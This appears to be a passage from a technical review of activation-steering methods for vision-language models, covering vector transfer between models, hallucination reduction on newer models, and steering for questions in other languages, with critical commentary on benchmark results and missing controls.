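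Gan and colleagues do not compare their vectors with random ones. This matters because, in the MAST experiments, a random vector raised LLaVA-1.5's average on the same benchmark by 1.4 points. A vector made from attribute words such as "red" also improved PaliGemma2 3B's spatial accuracy. The researchers suggest it helped the model identify the objects in question, but the improvement could also come from adding any vector.

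They then tested five other datasets, keeping the layer and strength chosen on CV-Bench and using 25 or 50 questions from each dataset only to choose which tokens to steer. Mean shift raised scores in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain across all 15 was 7.6 points. The largest gain was for Idefics3 on CLEVR, from 59.8% to 94.0%. Excluding that result, the average gain was 5.7 points. Without steering, Idefics3 had scored 66.5% on Super-CLEVR, a harder dataset, so it could evidently already count CLEVR's shapes. Something else, perhaps the way it chose or formatted its answers, was lowering its CLEVR score.

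All of these tests measure visual skill rather than hallucination. The paper's clearest evidence of vector transfer comes from an experiment in which the researchers added a "red" direction from Gemma 2 9B to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma2 10B. "Orange" became most probable at a strength of 50, and "red" became most probable beyond 75. The direction kept its meaning after the backbone had learned to process images, but it made the model name a colour that the picture did not show.

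Other closely related models also share directions. The WhatIfVis experiments transferred a direction from fine-tuned models to the originals. *Analyzing Finetuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, 2025) similarly recovers fine-tuned concepts by adding vectors to the original model.

### Converting a vector for a different model

*VISCOT-STEER* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) moves vectors between models whose hidden states differ in size. The vectors come from DeepEyes-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further to examine images step by step. This model writes some reasoning, draws a box around the relevant part of the image, receives an enlarged crop, and repeats this until it can answer.

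The researchers gave DeepEyes 1,000 images and questions with three different prompts. One asked for the full procedure, another ruled out zooming in, and another ruled out written reasoning. The hidden states of the last prompt token give two vectors, from layers 12 and 22 respectively:

v_grounding = average of [h(full procedure) − h(no zooming)]

v_reasoning = average of [h(full procedure) − h(no reasoning)]

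The same model receives all three prompts, so these vectors may represent a request to zoom in or to reason rather than the ability to do either well.

The method for converting a vector to another model treats its numbers as samples of a wave, resamples the wave to the number of points the new model needs, and restores the vector's original magnitude. It uses no information about the target model's coordinates. Because the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary, there is no obvious reason for the converted vector to be closer to the right direction than a random one. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

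While the target model writes, the grounding vector is active only during box coordinates and the reasoning vector only during reasoning. The final answer gets neither. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs, and on HR-Bench 4K, another high-resolution test:

| Target model | V* | Wrong answers on V* (calculated) | HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
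| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% → 93.7% | 46 → 12 | 68.1% → 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.5% → 66.5% | 87 → 64 | 48.1% → 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% → 92.7% | 26 → 14 | 78.1% → 79.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.6% → 72.3% | 58 → 53 | 36.3% → 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.2% → 94.2% | 15 → 11 | 86.8% → 86.8% |

DeepEyes is derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B belongs with the easier transfers in the previous section. The other four are real conversions, though Wang and colleagues tuned the layers and strength for each target.

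Tests of each vector alone suggest that the grounding vector, the part of the procedure concerned with looking at the image, lost most of its effect in the conversion. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either vector alone raised V* accuracy to 86.4%, and the grounding vector improved the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct regions from 0.31 to 0.34. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the reasoning vector alone reached 92.2%, almost the full gain, while the grounding vector alone corrected only one answer on net and slightly lowered the scores on two other benchmarks. Much of the remaining gain may come from pushing the model to write more reasoning before answering.

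The researchers also tried a map fitted to both models. They ran the two models on the same examples and looked for the rotation or reflection that best aligned the resulting differences, X_source and X_target:

minimise |X_source R − X_target|² subject to RᵀR = I

Wang and colleagues first express the differences in terms of each model's principal components. On Qwen3-VL-4B, this map gave exactly the same V* accuracy as resampling, overall and in both of the benchmark's categories. They conclude that the method does not depend on a particular map. However, if the vector's direction mattered much, a map fitted to the target's coordinates should do better than one that ignores them. The experiments do not include a random vector of the same length, active at the same moments, which would show how much the direction contributes.

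Having to fit a map also removes part of the reason to transfer a vector. The user has to run the target model on the contrasting prompts to fit the map, and could then average the target's own activation differences instead of using a vector from DeepEyes. As in Gan and colleagues' work, none of the benchmarks measures hallucination.

### The same recipe on newer models

Hallucination research has mostly used method transfer, which means computing a new vector for each model. The most common test model is LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. *GrAInS* (2026), which builds vectors from the tokens that most influence a preferred answer, also reports its main hallucination result on an older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. The method lowered that model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 62.4% to 51.4%, or about 11 fewer hallucinated answers out of 96.

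Newer models make fewer errors to begin with, so a smaller drop in percentage points does not necessarily mean that a method works less well. The table therefore also shows the relative change in CHAIRs:

| Method | Older model | CHAIRs | Change | Newer or stronger model | CHAIRs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, as rerun for REVIS | LLaVA-1.5 | 54% → 35% | −35% | Qwen2.5-VL | 31% → 35% | +13% |
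| REVIS | LLaVA-1.5 | 54% → 30% | −44% | Qwen2.5-VL | 31% → 25% | −19% |
| Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 30.8% | −40% | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | −9% |
| Prefill-Time Intervention | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4% → 15.4% | −68% | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 25.8% → 19.2% | −26% |
| TLVS | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0% → 31.2% | −32% | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.0% → 12.0% | −50% |
| SAVE | LLaVA-1.6 | 31.2% → 21.4% | −31% | Qwen2-VL | 40.0% → 20.2% | −50% |

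The relative benefit also shrank for four of the six methods. The exceptions were TLVS and SAVE, but TLVS made Qwen2.5-VL name fewer real objects, which it did not do to LLaVA-1.5, and SAVE replaced Qwen2-VL's entire hidden state with an autoencoder's reconstruction.

Gains on questions with fixed answers shrank more clearly on newer models. TLVS added 4.7 points on POPE for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-VL, while MAST added 17.06 points on CV-Bench for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.44 for Qwen2-VL. Weak models have faults that are easy to correct, such as a strong preference for "yes" or replies in the wrong format. Once newer training removes these, a larger share of the remaining errors will be failures of perception or mistakes in the answer key, which steering cannot fix. Researchers may also have designed their methods around LLaVA-1.5.

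The newest model in the table is Qwen2.5-VL. Earlier sections give less direct evidence on newer models, which consists of the scaling of components in Qwen3-VL-8B, REVIS's general-benchmark test on that model, and the WhatIfVis direction in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

### Questions in other languages

The language of a question can change how accurately a model answers it about the same image. On POPE's random COCO split, LLaVA-1.5 is 88.5% accurate in English, 81.0% in Chinese and 63.0% in Spanish. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *CLAIM* that the model's middle layers attend up to about a third less to the relevant object when the question is not in English.

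CLAIM moves the outputs of selected attention heads towards what they would be in English. The researchers asked "What is it in the image?" about 1,000 COCO photographs, once in English and once in the target language. They selected the heads from which a classifier could best tell the two languages apart when the last token could read only from the image. For each of these heads, with output O, the vector is

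S = average of (O_English − O_target language)

CLAIM adds αS to the head's output whenever it processes a question in the target language.

Steering improved POPE scores by an average of 12.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.1 for Qwen-VL-Chat across all nine splits and five languages. (The abstract's figure of 13.56% is a relative increase.) LLaVA-1.5's Spanish accuracy on the random COCO split rose from 63.0% to 87.3%. But Ye and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of heads using one of the POPE splits they report.

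The unsteered Spanish scores suggest that LLaVA-1.5 was answering "no" too often. They stay between 62% and 64% on all nine splits, although absent objects are much harder to rule out on some splits than on others. A model that answered "no" to every absent object and to 74% of present ones would score 63% on every split. If LLaVA-1.5 was doing something like this, a constant push towards "yes" could have produced much of the gain. The paper reports only accuracy for POPE, not how often the model answered "yes" before and after steering.

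Ye and colleagues also applied the vector from English and Chinese to questions in other languages, which is a direct test of vector transfer. The table averages four unseen languages on the random COCO split:

| Model | Unsteered | Chinese vector | Vector for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.6% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 69.9% | 76.5% | 81.3% |

A vector borrowed from another language kept 90% of the benefit on LLaVA-1.5 and 58% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Several languages therefore share much of their difference from English, though a shared correction to the balance of "yes" and "no" answers would transfer in the same way.

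CLAIM improved LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 12.1 points. Rerunning the method on LLaVA-NeXT, which handles other languages better, produced an average gain of 4.0 points. With steering, the two models scored almost the same, at 81.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.9% for LLaVA-NeXT, so CLAIM mainly helped the weaker model catch up.

Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *VEPO* that steering a model towards English at run time can also change the language it writes in, so that it answers a Hindi question in English, for example. They give no figure for how often this happens. CLAIM's scores can't show whether it does, because Ye and colleagues count an answer as correct if its meaning matches the label, regardless of wording. The problem would matter far more in multimodal translation, where writing in the right language is part of the task.

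VEPO trains the model instead of intervening at run time. It masks the fifth of the image that receives the most attention when the question is in English, then trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability with the full image than with the masked one. Fu and colleagues report that this raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 on POPE in Hindi from 30.2% to 64.4%. A model that always answered yes would score 66.7%, so the Hindi result is not clear evidence of better grounding.

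### Evidence in low-resource languages

In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) test a harder task, in which the model receives a claim, a written passage of evidence and an image, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They machine-translated the claims and passages into eight languages and tested all 81 combinations of claim and evidence language. Qwen3-VL 4B averaged 50.0% with English evidence but only 38.2% with evidence in Javanese, Welsh, Māori or Tigrinya, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

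ORBIT computes one vector for claims and another for evidence in each language, using 372 translated examples. For evidence, with the claim in English and the image unchanged,

v = average of [h(evidence in English) − h(evidence in target language)]

where h is the average hidden state over the evidence tokens. It adds the vectors to all the claim and evidence tokens at one layer. If both texts are in other languages, it scales the two vectors so that they shift the hidden states by equal amounts.

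The table gives the change in percentage points, and its last column shows the effect of CLAIM's recipe in the same experiments. The high-resource languages are English, Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese and Japanese.

| Model | Low-resource evidence: accuracy | F1 | High-resource evidence: accuracy | F1 | CLAIM, low-resource accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | +2.12 | +2.20 | +1.24 | −0.71 | +0.94 |
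| Gemma 4 E2B | +1.66 | +2.89 | +2.31 | +0.74 | +0.79 |
| LFM2-VL 3B | +3.85 | +4.55 | +3.00 | +3.87 | +2.79 |

ORBIT's method works on all three models, but on Qwen3-VL it recovers less than a fifth of the accuracy lost when the evidence is in a low-resource language. CLAIM's gains are much smaller here than on POPE. Trieu and colleagues had to reimplement CLAIM without its code, and the method's edit to the final token may suit a short question better than a long passage.

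Steering also made Qwen3-VL worse at recognising insufficient evidence. When the evidence was in English and the claim in Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese or Japanese, its F1 on that label fell by 10 to 12 points, because the vector pushed uncertain cases towards "supported" or "refuted". Someone using steering to reduce hallucination would want the model to become more likely to label such cases as lacking evidence.

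Trieu and colleagues ran controls with vectors from the wrong language and concluded that the gains depend on matching the language. This differs from CLAIM, whose Chinese vector worked well in Spanish and Russian. The tasks may explain the difference, since a passage of evidence requires far more understanding of the language than a yes-or-no question about an object. Qwen3-VL's unsteered accuracy was also lower in languages with longer evidence vectors, with a correlation of −0.986. A developer could use vector length to find the languages a model handles badly before running a full test.

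ORBIT measures fact verification, where many of the model's errors probably come from failing to understand the text rather than from ignoring the image. ORBIT and CLAIM both build vectors to correct for language, but neither tests whether a vector made to reduce hallucination in English, such as VTI's, also reduces it when the question is in Spanish.
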